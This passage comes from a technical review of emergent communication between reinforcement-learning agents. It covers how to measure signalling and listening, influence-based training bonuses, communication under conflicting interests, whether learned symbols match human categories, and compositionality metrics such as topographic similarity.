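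They drew replacements uniformly because influence measures based on mutual information can miss rare but important messages. Suppose one agent says u 99 per cent of the time and v 1 per cent of the time, and its partner always repeats what it hears. The first agent completely determines what its partner says, but the mutual information is only 0.06. If u and v are equally likely replacements, it is 0.69. Cases like this suggest that a low score can be misleading if a few messages dominate, although Lazaridou and Baroni's survey describes high causal influence as both necessary and sufficient for positive listening.

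Uniform replacement may give the receiver symbols that the sender never uses in that kind of situation, or never uses at all. The result then shows what the receiver could be made to do, which may differ from what happens in normal play. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) instead shuffles messages that the sender produced, holds the receiver's state fixed, and measures the change in the receiver's action probabilities. According to the paper, such an effect does not establish that the symbol has a meaning people could interpret.

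Recent tests go further and check whether the receiver follows the content of a message. The agents in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) are language models, but the design would suit invented codes too. In each of its 1,000 pairs of examples, the receiver's context stays the same, but one fact that only the sender knows changes, and the right answer changes with it. Swapping the two messages should then swap the receiver's answers. If any message helps equally, the receiver is responding only to the presence of a channel. In a harder task, one agent asks for an entry in a table and another sends it back. The researchers alter the entry and check whether the final answer changes to match.

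*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adapts positive signalling, positive listening and causal influence to language-model agents that exchange vectors. It also keeps the amount of computation equal across conditions, since a channel might help just by giving the receiver more computation.

Researchers still use weaker evidence. Li and colleagues, whose predators hunted with 32-bit messages, measured listening by how well a classifier could predict an agent's actions from the messages it had received. But if two predators see the same prey, one's messages could predict the other's actions without causing them. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates listening with a single episode in which one agent finds the prey and broadcasts, and another then turns around and heads toward it. This suggests listening,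 but the second agent might have turned anyway. Inspecting the network can show only that an agent is not listening, which must be true if all the weights that connect messages to the receiver are zero. In the matrix games, those weights were about as large as the weights for the payoffs, yet the messages had almost no effect.

### Training agents to influence and to listen

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues found that agents often never start to use their channel (*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The same can happen in Lewis's game when one state is much more common than the other, because the receiver gains little from listening to signals that are still mostly random.

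Jaques and colleagues tried to solve this by paying senders for influence. For each other agent j, the sender's bonus was

D_KL[ p(a_j | m, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

This measures how far the actual message m moved agent j's action probabilities from their average over the messages the sender might have sent. Only the part of the network that chose messages received the bonus, while the part that chose actions learned from the task reward alone. The researchers argued that a receiver trained this way is free to ignore useless messages, so a sender can gain influence only by sending useful ones.

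Jaques and colleagues tested the method in two games where agents collect apples and each can gain by leaving the work or the restraint to others. Agents with the influence bonus learned faster and earned more as a group for most of training. In one game, the best setting gave no task reward to the part of the agent that chose messages. Influence was concentrated in a few moments, exceeding its average in fewer than 10 per cent of time steps. Across 100 training conditions per game, agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.34. These figures fit the claim that the messages were useful, but a well-tuned training run might independently make agents more responsive to messages and better at collecting apples. Jaques and colleagues add that because their agents met repeatedly, a sender that misled others would lose its influence, which might not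 hold in a single encounter.

Eccles and colleagues got no benefit from the same kind of bonus. In their simpler task, the sender and the receiver each saw a handwritten digit, the sender chose one of 20 messages, and the receiver had to give the sum of the two digits. They point out that, for a given receiver, the most influential message does not depend on the sender's digit. A sender could therefore earn the bonus by always sending that message.

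Their own method acts on both ends of the channel. One added term pushes the sender to use many different messages overall but to be fairly consistent in any one situation. The other pushes the receiver to act differently from how it would act without the message. Neither term favours a useful code, and the researchers expected most ways of satisfying them to be no help with the task. The terms only get the channel into use, so that ordinary reward has something to improve. Each setting had 50 runs:

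| Added training term | Runs that found a useful code |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Reward for influence | 0% |
| Listening | 88% |
| Signalling | 98% |
| Signalling and listening | 100% |

With the listening term, the sender's potential gain from the channel rose before the receiver's. With the signalling term, the receiver's rose first. Both results fitted the explanation. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) later extended the signalling term to messages made of real numbers.

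Once training rewards listening, a high listening score is no longer good evidence that messages are useful, so Eccles and colleagues checked by other means. In a second game, one agent could find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels, but only its partner, the collector, could reach it, and the collector had to search for it. The two added terms raised the share of runs with useful communication from 28 to 94 per cent. The researchers took a typical pair and found a symbol that coincided with treasure in the rightmost tunnel 75 per cent of the time. When they overrode the channel to send this symbol constantly, the collector reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, instead of 101. The symbol therefore both tracked the treasure and directed the collector, and these two facts together support a translation much more strongly than either does alone.

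The typical pair's code was simple because it covered only one tunnel and left the collector to search the others. The pair with the highest reward had a code that was harder to read. It used several symbols, and none of them corresponded to a single tunnel more than 56 per cent of the time.

### When the agents' interests diverge

It is less certain that messages do anything if the sender might gain by misleading the receiver. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had agents bargain with each other. Self-interested agents could negotiate fairly using messages that already had a meaning in the game, but they failed to make use of symbols that had no prior meaning. Agents trained to maximize their partner's reward as well as their own did learn to negotiate with those symbols. Cao and colleagues took this as a sign that language needs cooperation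 to emerge.

Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, found that partial cooperation is enough for communication to emerge. In their game, the sender and receiver have different targets on a circle, separated by a fixed angle that ranges from 0 degrees for identical interests to 180 degrees for opposite ones. The sender sends a message about where the targets are, the receiver picks a point, and each agent loses more the further that point is from its own target. Without any information, the receiver picks a point that is on average 90 degrees from each target. If the sender revealed everything, the receiver would pick its own target and the sender would miss by the full angle between them. Revealing everything therefore benefits the sender only if that angle is below 90 degrees, although vaguer messages might still help both agents at larger angles.

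Agents trained with standard methods did learn to communicate when their interests partly conflicted, but they passed on less information as the conflict grew. This roughly agrees with a much older result in economics by Crawford and Sobel. As Jaques and colleagues summarise that result, the information communicated is proportional to the agents' common interest.

Measuring causal influence does not show whether a sender informed its partner or deceived it, because a successful lie also changes what the receiver does. Noukhovitch and colleagues separate communication, which benefits both agents, from manipulation, in which the sender gains at the receiver's expense. Telling the two apart requires comparing each agent's result with what it would have got without a channel. Eccles and colleagues worry that their own method, which trains agents to signal and listen, could also make them easier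 to exploit.

Conflicting interests can also keep a protocol from settling. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) studies a sender that wants the receiver to choose a somewhat higher or lower value than the receiver prefers. Very small differences of interest had no effect, but with larger ones, every simulation ended in cycles. Because the receiver occasionally experimented, it never interpreted messages quite as a stable code would require. The sender adjusted its messages in response, and the receiver's interpretation then shifted again. The messages may pass every test of signalling and listening at any given moment, but a dictionary made at one point in the cycle would be wrong at another.

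## Do the symbols stand for things humans would name?

A receiver may depend on every message it gets even though the messages track something no person has a word for. As early as 2016, *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* reported pilot experiments suggesting that agents could succeed with codes that did not match the meanings of ordinary words. Games with images are the best way to study this, because with symbolic input the experimenter has already divided the world into attributes.

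### Symbols for photographs

In the 2016 photograph game, the sender saw a target and a distractor and sent one symbol. Lazaridou and colleagues wanted to know whether the symbols stood for kinds of objects. Earlier research had sorted their 463 concepts into 20 broader categories, such as mammals and weapons. If the symbols stood for categories like these, the sender should use the same symbol for a bayonet and a gun, but a different one for a cow.

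A score called purity measures how well the symbols match human categories. Each concept is assigned to the symbol that the sender used for it most often, and purity is the share of concepts that belong to the most common category for their symbol. One sender design, which compared the two images feature by feature, used 38 of its 100 symbols and reached a purity of 41 per cent, 23 points above what random assignment would give. A simpler design used only two symbols and reached 19 per cent, still above chance. Its symbols seemed to divide the concepts roughly into living and non-living things, a distinction that some psychologists consider the most basic in human thought.

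Those two symbols must have meant more than "living" and "non-living", because the agents succeeded in 99 per cent of rounds. If each symbol stood for a fixed kind of thing, both photographs would fall under the same symbol about half the time and the receiver would have to guess, limiting the pair to about 75 per cent at most. The sender's choice must therefore have depended on the distractor as well as the target. A symbol might have meant something like "the more animal-like of the two".

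Lazaridou and colleagues also tried showing the two agents different photographs of the same concepts, so the agents could no longer rely on details of one particular picture. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The better sender still succeeded 100 per cent of the time, and its purity rose from 41 to 45 per cent, which the researchers took as a small step toward concepts. But the purity expected by chance rose too. In three of the four settings tried in both games, the margin over chance was smaller with different photographs than with identical ones.

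### How the agents represented the images

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt both games with the better sender, the same 463 concepts and 100 symbols. They trained agents on each game from 100 random starting points. They studied how the agents represented the images internally, rather than the symbols.

Each image first passed through a vision network, which turned it into a list of 4,096 numbers. Each agent then converted this list into a shorter one of its own. The numbers in one agent's list have no fixed correspondence to the numbers in the other's, so comparing them directly would be meaningless. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares the relations between images instead:

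1. For every pair of images, compute how similar the first system's two lists are.
2. Do the same for the second system.
3. Rank the pairs by similarity in each system, and correlate the two rankings.

Suppose one system ranks two beavers as the most similar pair, followed by a beaver and a dog, then a beaver and a gun. A second system that ranks the pairs in the same order scores 1, whatever its actual similarity values are. A score near 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

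The vision network had learned to recognise objects, so its output should already have placed two images of beavers close together. Bouchacourt and Baroni expected the agents to preserve this structure, since the game required them to tell different concepts apart. In the 96 successful runs of the same-image game, the sender and receiver matched each other almost perfectly (0.98), but each scored only 0.33 against the input. In the four failed runs, the agents matched each other less (0.39) and stayed closer to the input (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver). It seems that the agents had to move away from the input to agree.

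On average, photographs of the same concept were less alike in the sender's representation than in the input. In the input, two such photographs were 1.94 standard deviations more similar than an average pair, and in the sender's representation only 0.57. The similarity of two avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. This is evidence against the possibility that the agents merged all dogs into one because they never had to tell one dog from another. Merging would have changed the similarity rankings and preserved the concept of a dog, but it should also have made photographs of the same concept more alike.

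The different-image game reduced these oddities but did not remove them. Only 19 of its 100 runs succeeded, and in those the agents scored 0.90 with each other, while their scores with the input were 0.40 and 0.37. Photographs of the same concept still moved apart, though less far. Photographs from the same broad category, such as furniture, moved slightly closer together.

### Success on noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested trained agents on noise by replacing the two images with two lists of random numbers. These lists seem to have gone straight to the agents in place of the vision network's output. The table gives the percentage of rounds the agents won, where guessing would win 50 per cent.

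| Training | Tested on the same images | Tested on different images | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same images | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Different images | 98 | 83 | 87 |

A code based on low-level comparisons would explain this. Suppose symbol a means "the target has more of feature 7 than the other one" and b means "the target has less". With any two lists of random numbers, one will have the higher value for feature 7, so the code works as well on noise as on photographs.

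A second test supports this explanation. The researchers showed the sender 1,000 pairs of noise inputs, first with one member as the target and then with the other. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs. A comparative code has to behave this way, because "more" becomes "less" when the target changes. A code that described only the target would be expected to change symbols in at most 99 per cent of pairs, slightly below the observed rate. Two random targets would share a symbol 1 per cent of the time if the sender used all 100 symbols equally often, and more often if it used some symbols more than others.

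The noise test does not establish Bouchacourt and Baroni's conclusion that the agents extracted no concept-level information from the photographs. Two people who agree on which of two clouds looks more like a dog are using their concept of a dog. The agents' features came from a network trained to recognise objects, so one random list may happen to look more dog-like than another. Bouchacourt and Baroni's own table also shows that the symbols carried some information about concepts. When the agents saw different photographs, they still won 72 or 83 per cent of rounds, so the symbols must have conveyed something that photographs of one concept have in common, though it could have been a typical colour or background rather than the kind of object.

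Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, repeated the experiment with newer vision networks and a sender that saw only the target. Again the agents' representations converged on each other and drifted away from the input. This happened with all three vision networks, and with one of them across 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length. The agents also did better than chance on noise. Since the sender could not see the distractor, a code that directly compares the two inputs cannot explain this.

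Kouwenhoven and colleagues then added a training penalty that kept the two agents' representations close to each other and to the input. This stopped the drift without reducing success on photographs. The agents still did better than chance on noise, so success on noise is not a reliable sign that agents' representations have drifted from the images. The penalty also did not help on a harder test, in which one picture might show a tree that had smashed into a car and the other a car that had smashed into a tree.

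### Why the reward allows arbitrary groups

There is a mathematical reason to expect codes like these. Consider a referential game with one randomly chosen distractor, a sender that sees only the target, and the best possible receiver. If message m covers a share p_m of all referents, the distractor falls under the same message with probability p_m, and the receiver then has to guess. The expected rate of success is

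1 − ½ · Σ_m p_m²

This formula depends only on the sizes of the groups. Ten equal groups give 95 per cent success whether each holds one kind of thing, such as dogs or cars, or referents assigned at random. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) derives the general version for any number of distractors and proves that an optimal code can group referents arbitrarily.

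They proved the opposite for a reconstruction game that penalizes the squared distance between the receiver's guess and the true referent. For each message, the receiver's best guess is the average of the referents that the message covers. The remaining error is the spread of those referents around their average, so the sender does best by grouping referents that are close together. If any available code groups referents better than chance, every optimal code also groups them better than chance.

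Both proofs assume a receiver that can learn any rule. Real networks learn some rules more easily than others, and this may favour sensible groups even when the reward does not. Ben Zion and colleagues measured how spread out the referents behind each message were, compared with the same number of referents assigned at random. With images of simple shapes, the spread was 18 per cent lower than random after referential training and 48 per cent lower after reconstruction training. With handwritten digits, the figures were 31 and 64 per cent. Referential training therefore produced looser groups than reconstruction training, but still tighter ones than random assignment. In the digit reconstruction game, the agents' messages identified the digit almost perfectly, although the agents were never given digit labels.

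The proofs use numerical distance as a stand-in for similarity of meaning, but the two don't always match. For example, two photographs of the same dog against different backgrounds may be far apart when compared pixel by pixel.

The candidates the receiver chooses from can also affect how closely a code matches human categories. Ben Zion and colleagues analysed a game in which the receiver never sees the target and must pick another member of its labelled category. The best codes in this game carry as much information about the labels as possible. If every wrong candidate has the same label as the target, a message that gives the label doesn't help the receiver choose, so the best codes should carry little information about it.

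### Learning from pixels

The 2018 experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues removed the ready-made vision network. The agents had to learn to see from the game's reward alone. Each image showed one object in one of eight colours and five shapes, and the object's position and the colour of the floor varied. The sender saw only the target. The researchers changed the game in small ways and looked at what the messages described:

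| Game | Candidates | Agents' views | Different messages | Success in training | What messages described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Same | 1,068 | 93.7% | Position |
| B | 2 | Same | 13 | 93.2% | No clear attribute |
| C | 2 | Different | 8 | 86.0% | Mostly colour |
| D (balanced colours and shapes) | 2 | Different | 5 | 90.4% | Colour |

In game A, the agents used 1,068 messages for 3,000 training images. The start of a message gave the object's horizontal position and the end gave its vertical position. People who play such games often describe position too. When the object appeared in a different place in each agent's image, position was no longer a reliable clue, and the agents switched to colour.

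Humans would name position and colour, but none of these protocols had a name for the object as a person would describe it, such as "red box". The reward gave the agents little reason to invent one. Game D had five messages, one for each of its five colours. By the formula above, messages that divide the objects into five equal groups should succeed 90 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate the agents achieved. Describing both colour and shape would have raised that rate by at most ten percentage points.

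To find out which attributes the sender's vision had picked up, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read them from its internal representation. In game A, the classifiers identified an object's shape 90 per cent of the time, but its colour only 25 per cent of the time. In game D, they identified shape 47 per cent of the time and colour 82 per cent. They also identified position 89 per cent of the time in game D, although the sender's messages did not use it. What an agent represents internally is therefore a poor guide to what its symbols mean.

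Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that protocols overfit to the game. Small changes in the set-up completely changed what the messages were about, even when they barely affected success. A translation worked out for game A would be useless in game C, even though both games used the same kinds of objects.

### How human categories get in through the vision network

The vision network in the photograph games of 2016 and 2018 had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had sorted into named categories. This training led the network to produce similar internal numbers for photographs with the same label, so the numbers the agents received already reflected the human categories.

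Lazaridou and colleagues sometimes made the human categories even more explicit by giving the agents the vision network's final output, 1,000 numbers that each gave the network's confidence in one category named by people. With 100 symbols available, purity was 46 per cent with this input and 41 per cent with the less explicit 4,096 numbers.

If a symbol matches a human category, the agents may only have attached a new label to a distinction they were given, much like agents with symbolic input. Bouchacourt and Baroni argued that the symbols fail to match human categories. That would be a more striking result, because it would mean the agents did not follow categories that were available to them.

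The rules of the game can also introduce human labels. Showing the agents two different photographs of a dog requires labels that identify which photographs show dogs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results suggest that changing the vision network does not solve the problem of agents drifting from the input. Their main network, DINOv2, had learned without human labels, while another, CLIP, had learned from images paired with text. The agents drifted furthest with CLIP.

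Some recent systems still use ready-made vision. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) passes ImageNet photographs through a fixed image encoder before the agents process them. *Cognitively-Inspired Emergent Communication via Knowledge Graphs for Assisting the Visually Impaired* (2025) observes that agents in image games often rely on colour or texture, and gives its own agents a graph of the objects in each scene and the relations between them. The graph may well make messages easier to read, but the agents no longer have to discover that the scene contains objects.

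### Showing each agent a distorted copy

In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021), Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni trained agents on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs without using the labels or a pretrained vision network. The sender saw one photograph and chose one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to find that photograph among 128. Random guessing would succeed 0.8 per cent of the time.

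In some runs, the program randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred each image during training, a technique known as data augmentation. The sender and receiver therefore saw different versions of the target. A code based on the exact brightness of certain pixels would fail, because those pixels no longer matched. The researchers also compared agents that had separate vision networks with agents that shared one. They then tested all of them on images of random pixels:

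| Training | Vision network | New photographs | Unfamiliar categories | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without distortion | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Without distortion | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| With distortion | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| With distortion | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

The distortions lowered success on photographs but reduced success on noise to chance, so judging the protocols by success alone would have meant picking the wrong ones.

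Agents that fail on noise may still use symbols with no meaning that people would recognise, so Dessì and colleagues compared the symbols with ImageNet labels, which they had kept out of training. They used a version of mutual information that runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Agents with separate vision networks scored 0.58 when trained with distortion and 0.50 without it. When agents shared a network and trained without distortion, their symbols had no detectable relation to the labels. The agents that scored 0.50 also succeeded on noise 43 per cent of the time, so a code can work on noise and still carry some information about human categories.

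The researchers also looked at random photographs for the nine symbols used most often by the sender trained on distorted images. One symbol was matched with birds on branches, another with dogs indoors, and another with things that glow in the dark. People can describe these groups, but English has no single word for them. Some groups overlapped, such as living things in grass and mammals in grass. The loose groupings helped the agents handle unfamiliar categories, because a new kind of bird on a branch still fitted an existing symbol.

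These agents were trained without human labels, but people chose how to distort the images. Cropping and recolouring them in effect taught the agents to ignore an object's exact position and shade. This is much weaker guidance than a list of categories. Dessì and colleagues left open whether the symbols were clear enough for a person to work with the agents.

### Games about groups of things

Human words mostly apply to many things at once, while a referential game asks only for one. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, argued that agents develop unreadable codes because of this, and compared three games:

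- In the reference game, both agents saw the same images and the sender had to indicate a single target.
- In the set game, both agents saw the same images, but the targets were different examples of one concept, such as several red triangles.
- In the concept game, the targets were again examples of one concept, but each agent saw different examples.

In the last two games, the concepts for coloured shapes included "blue", "red triangle" and "blue or rectangular". For photographs of birds, each concept was a species. The agents' vision networks learned along with the rest of the system. The table shows the success rate on concepts absent from training, where chance is 50 per cent. It also shows how closely messages matched concepts, on a scale from about 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement).

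| Game | Shapes: success | Shapes: match | Birds: success | Birds: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 98% | 0.04 | 89% | 0.05 |
| Set | 87% | 0.59 | 78% | 0.17 |
| Concept | 75% | 0.66 | 73% | 0.26 |

The more successful the agents were at a game, the less readable their messages were. For red triangles, the sender used a wide variety of messages in the reference game but usually the same string of five symbols in the concept game.

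Mu and Goodman next moved trained agents from one game to another without further training. Agents from the reference game scored 50 per cent on the shape concept game, which is chance, and 56 per cent on the bird concept game. Their code could pick out one picture but could not describe what several pictures had in common. Agents trained on concepts did reasonably well on the reference game, scoring 83 per cent with shapes and 82 per cent with birds. The reference-game agents' low scores on the concept games are good evidence that their messages did not mean "red triangle" in any sense that extended to other red triangles.

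The improvement came in a game where the experimenter chooses which things belong together. Agents rewarded for sorting birds by species have a reason to find a code for species, much as Ben Zion and colleagues' analysis of labelled categories would predict. The game therefore shows that agents can form and share a human concept from examples, but not that they would arrive at it unprompted. The match for birds was still weak at 0.26, so most of the variation in messages had little to do with species.

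Consistent messages can also be hard to analyse. In one protocol, the message for "green triangle" used symbols from the message for "green" but none from the message for "triangle". *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) uses the same shape games to search for word-like parts in messages.

### How perception and protocol shape each other

Colour appeared repeatedly in the pixel games, and the reason may have more to do with the networks than with the task. In *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) studied a referential game with 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four sizes and four shapes. They first trained vision networks to tell all 64 apart, which requires equal attention to all three attributes. Yet in representational similarity analysis, the networks' similarity rankings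 matched colour far better than size or shape, with scores of 0.63 for colour, 0.10 for size and 0.06 for shape. Ohmer and colleagues suggest this is because images reach the network as amounts of red, green and blue, so the network can read colour directly.

The researchers then created other biases on purpose. Normally, the training label for a picture of a tiny red cylinder puts all its weight on the class "tiny red cylinder". To create a bias toward colour, the researchers moved 60 per cent of that weight to the other 15 red objects, so that the vision network learned to represent all red things as alike. They did the same for size and shape, and paired agents with the same bias. Messages carried 0.87 of the possible information about the attribute the agents were biased toward, and 0.47 of the possible information about the others. When only one agent had the bias, it had more effect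 if that agent was the sender.

Communication also changed how the agents represented what they saw. When Ohmer and colleagues let the vision networks keep learning during the game, a receiver that started with the usual bias toward colour got better at distinguishing shapes if its partner's messages were mainly about shape. Its representations moved closer to its partner's. A similar process might explain part of the agreement that Bouchacourt and Baroni found between sender and receiver, although their vision network stayed fixed and only the later layers could adapt.

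A symbol for red may thus reflect a real regularity in the objects and still exist because of the way a camera stores light. When the researchers strengthened colour, size and shape together in the agents' vision, messages covered the three attributes more evenly and success rose slightly, from 95.9 to 96.8 per cent. To do this, however, they had to give the vision networks information in advance about which objects were alike in each attribute.

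## Are messages built from parts with stable meanings?

A protocol is compositional if the meaning of each message follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. In English, for example, someone who knows the words "red" and "square" can understand "red square" without having heard the phrase before. If a protocol has four symbols for colours and four for shapes, a person who learns those eight meanings can read all sixteen combinations. In a holistic protocol, each message is an arbitrary label whose parts mean nothing alone, so a translator needs a separate dictionary entry for every message.

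### Twenty-four codes for four objects

The usual measure of compositionality is topographic similarity, which captures whether similar objects have similar messages. It appears in 26 of the studies that Bailey and colleagues reviewed. Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, give the standard recipe:

1. For every pair of objects, count the attributes that differ.
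2. For the two messages, count the fewest symbols one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.
3. Rank the pairs by each count, and correlate the two rankings.

Suppose the objects are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, and the possible messages are aa, ab, ba and bb. There are 24 ways to give each object its own message. The readable code below matches objects to messages in the order listed, so the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. The scrambled code swaps the messages of the two blue objects.

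| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Symbols that differ (readable code) | Symbols that differ (scrambled code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the readable code, the columns match, so topographic similarity is 1. For the scrambled code, each column averages 4/3, the products of the deviations from that average add up to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3. Topographic similarity is therefore −2/3 divided by 4/3, or −0.5. Ranking the pairs doesn't change either result because each column contains only two different values.

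Agents win the game every time with any of the 24 codes, but only eight of the codes score 1. Those eight come from two choices for which position gives the colour, two for which symbol means red, and two for which symbol means circle. The other 16 score −0.5, so the average over all 24 is 0.

The parts of the 16 low-scoring codes also have stable meanings. In the scrambled code, the first symbol still gives the colour. The second is a for the red circle and the blue square, and b for the red square and the blue circle. If people had a word for "red circle or blue square", they would call this code perfectly compositional. The same is true of all 16, since one position gives either the colour or the shape and the other separates these two groups. Topographic similarity therefore measures how well a code matches the attributes the experimenter listed, and a low score may mean that the parts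 have stable meanings that aren't on the list.

Larger worlds allow far more codes that no one could read. Three attributes with four values each give 64 objects, and three-symbol messages from a vocabulary of four symbols also number 64. The objects and messages can be paired one-to-one in 64!, or about 1.3 × 10^89, ways. Only 3! × (4!)³ = 82,944 of these codes, about one in 10^84, give each attribute its own position and each value its own symbol there. Training does not pick codes at random, so this fraction is not the probability that agents will find a readable one. But as in Li and Bowling's game with 32 objects, reward alone does not favour the readable codes.

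### The question game

In a world of 64 objects like this one, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested what it takes to get a compositional protocol. Each object had one of four colours, four styles and four shapes. One agent, the answerer, saw the object. The other, the questioner, saw only a task, which was an ordered pair of attributes such as colour and shape. A game went as follows:

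1. The questioner sent one symbol.
2. The answerer, who did not know the task, replied with one symbol.
3. The agents exchanged one more question and answer.
4. The questioner named the object's values for the two attributes in the task.

Both agents earned 1 if both values were right and −10 otherwise, and both learned by REINFORCE. The researchers trained them on 80 per cent of the objects and tested them on the rest, which combined familiar values in new ways. They tried three settings:

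| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer has memory | Training objects, both values right | New objects, both values right | New objects, at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

The test was small. The percentages are consistent with 78 cases (13 objects with six tasks each), of which the agents got 20, 30 and 58 fully right.

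When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies to name the whole object. The questioner then picked out the two values it needed. Two replies from 64 symbols allow 4,096 combinations, enough for one object to have several names. For example, both "14, 31" and "40, 1" meant a filled red triangle. The agents were using a codebook, which had no agreed entries for new objects. Still, the questioner named about 53 per cent of the individual values of new objects correctly, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The answerer apparently gave a new object a name that resembled those of similar training objects, so the codebook was not completely arbitrary.

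The researchers then cut the vocabularies to three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, enough for one per attribute and one per value, but the agents did not use them that way. The questioner's first symbol identified the whole task: X for style and shape, Y for colour and shape, and Z for colour and style, in either order. Its second symbol was inconsistent and served no purpose. This left the answerer only 16 combinations of values to tell apart, and it labelled each with a pair of replies, a strategy Kottur and colleagues call set partitioning. The second reply had no meaning without the first, and the same symbol stood for different attributes in different tasks, so the twelve answer symbols had no consistent translation into the twelve values.

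In the last setting, the answerer had four symbols and its memory was wiped between rounds, so it could not tell the first question from the second. Now the symbols had stable meanings. The questioner used X to ask for colour, Y for shape and Z for style. In reply to X, 1 always meant blue and 4 meant red. In reply to Y, 1 meant triangle and 2 meant square. To learn the shape and colour of a red square, the questioner sent Y and received 2, then sent X and received 4. An answer symbol could still mean different things, but the question always determined which.

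These limits left the agents with almost no other way to win. Two replies from four symbols allow 16 combinations, exactly as many as there are pairs of colour and shape, so the replies can't carry any other information. Without memory, a reply can depend only on the object and the current question. Suppose the questioner always asks X and Y when it needs colour and shape, and X and Z when it needs colour and style. The reply to X can then depend only on colour, because colour is the only attribute in both pairs. By the same argument, the replies to Y and Z each depend on a single attribute.

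This argument depends on both limits. If the answerer had kept its memory, set partitioning would have worked perfectly with four symbols, since two replies could still label 16 combinations in any order. If it had kept twelve symbols, each reply could have carried extra information. Kottur and colleagues conclude that a compositional language does not emerge unless the agents have an explicit need for it. The argument above suggests a slightly stronger conclusion, that they obtained a readable code by ruling out nearly all the unreadable ones.

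The researchers also traced when each meaning settled. By about the 20th round of training, the questioner consistently used the same first symbol for each task except style followed by colour. The symbol for that task settled only around round 170, and the agents reached perfect accuracy right after. Most of the other meanings appeared within 25 rounds, during which accuracy rose from 40 to 80 per cent.

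Even the readable code failed on a quarter of new cases. The questioner usually asked the right questions, but the answerer gave wrong replies about unfamiliar objects, such as the wrong colour when asked for a colour. Kottur and colleagues suspect the part of the network that takes in the object. (Whether agents need a compositional protocol to describe new things at all is the subject of the next section.)

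### Measuring stable parts directly

Topographic similarity compares whole messages and does not identify which part carries which meaning. Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues proposed two measures in 2020 that do. Positional disentanglement is high if each position in a message is about one attribute:

(1/L) · Σ_j [ I(m_j; a₁) − I(m_j; a₂) ] / H(m_j)

L is the message length and m_j is the symbol in position j. I is mutual information, a₁ is the attribute m_j is most informative about, and a₂ is the attribute it is second most informative about. H(m_j) is the symbol's entropy, which measures how much the symbol varies. A position scores 1 if it depends on only one attribute, and 0 if it is equally informative about two.

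Bag-of-symbols disentanglement measures whether each symbol belongs to one attribute, regardless of its position. It uses the same formula, but replaces m_j with the number of times a given symbol occurs in the message and averages over the vocabulary instead of positions.

The table shows all three measures applied to codes for the four objects. The last two codes have separate symbols for colours (p, q) and shapes (x, y).

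| Code | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Topographic similarity | Positional | Bag of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | aa | ab | ba | bb | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scrambled | aa | ab | bb | ba | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Separate symbols, fixed order | px | py | qx | qy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate symbols, varying order | px | yp | xq | qy | undefined | 0 | 1 |

The readable code scores 0 on the bag-of-symbols measure, lower than the scrambled code, because *a* means red in one position and circle in the other. The code with varying order is just as easy to read, since *p* always means red and *x* always means circle, but its positional score is 0. Topographic similarity cannot score it because every pair of its messages is two changes apart, which leaves no variation to correlate. English also allows some free order, as in Bailey and colleagues' example of "My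 dog is large" and "He is big, my hound".

That example also contains synonyms, which lower the scores of good codes. Suppose each colour and each shape has two symbols and the sender picks between them at random, always giving the colour first. A person could learn this code from an eight-word dictionary. But its bag-of-symbols score is about 0.38, and its positional score is 0.5 because half the variation in each position comes from the random choice between synonyms.

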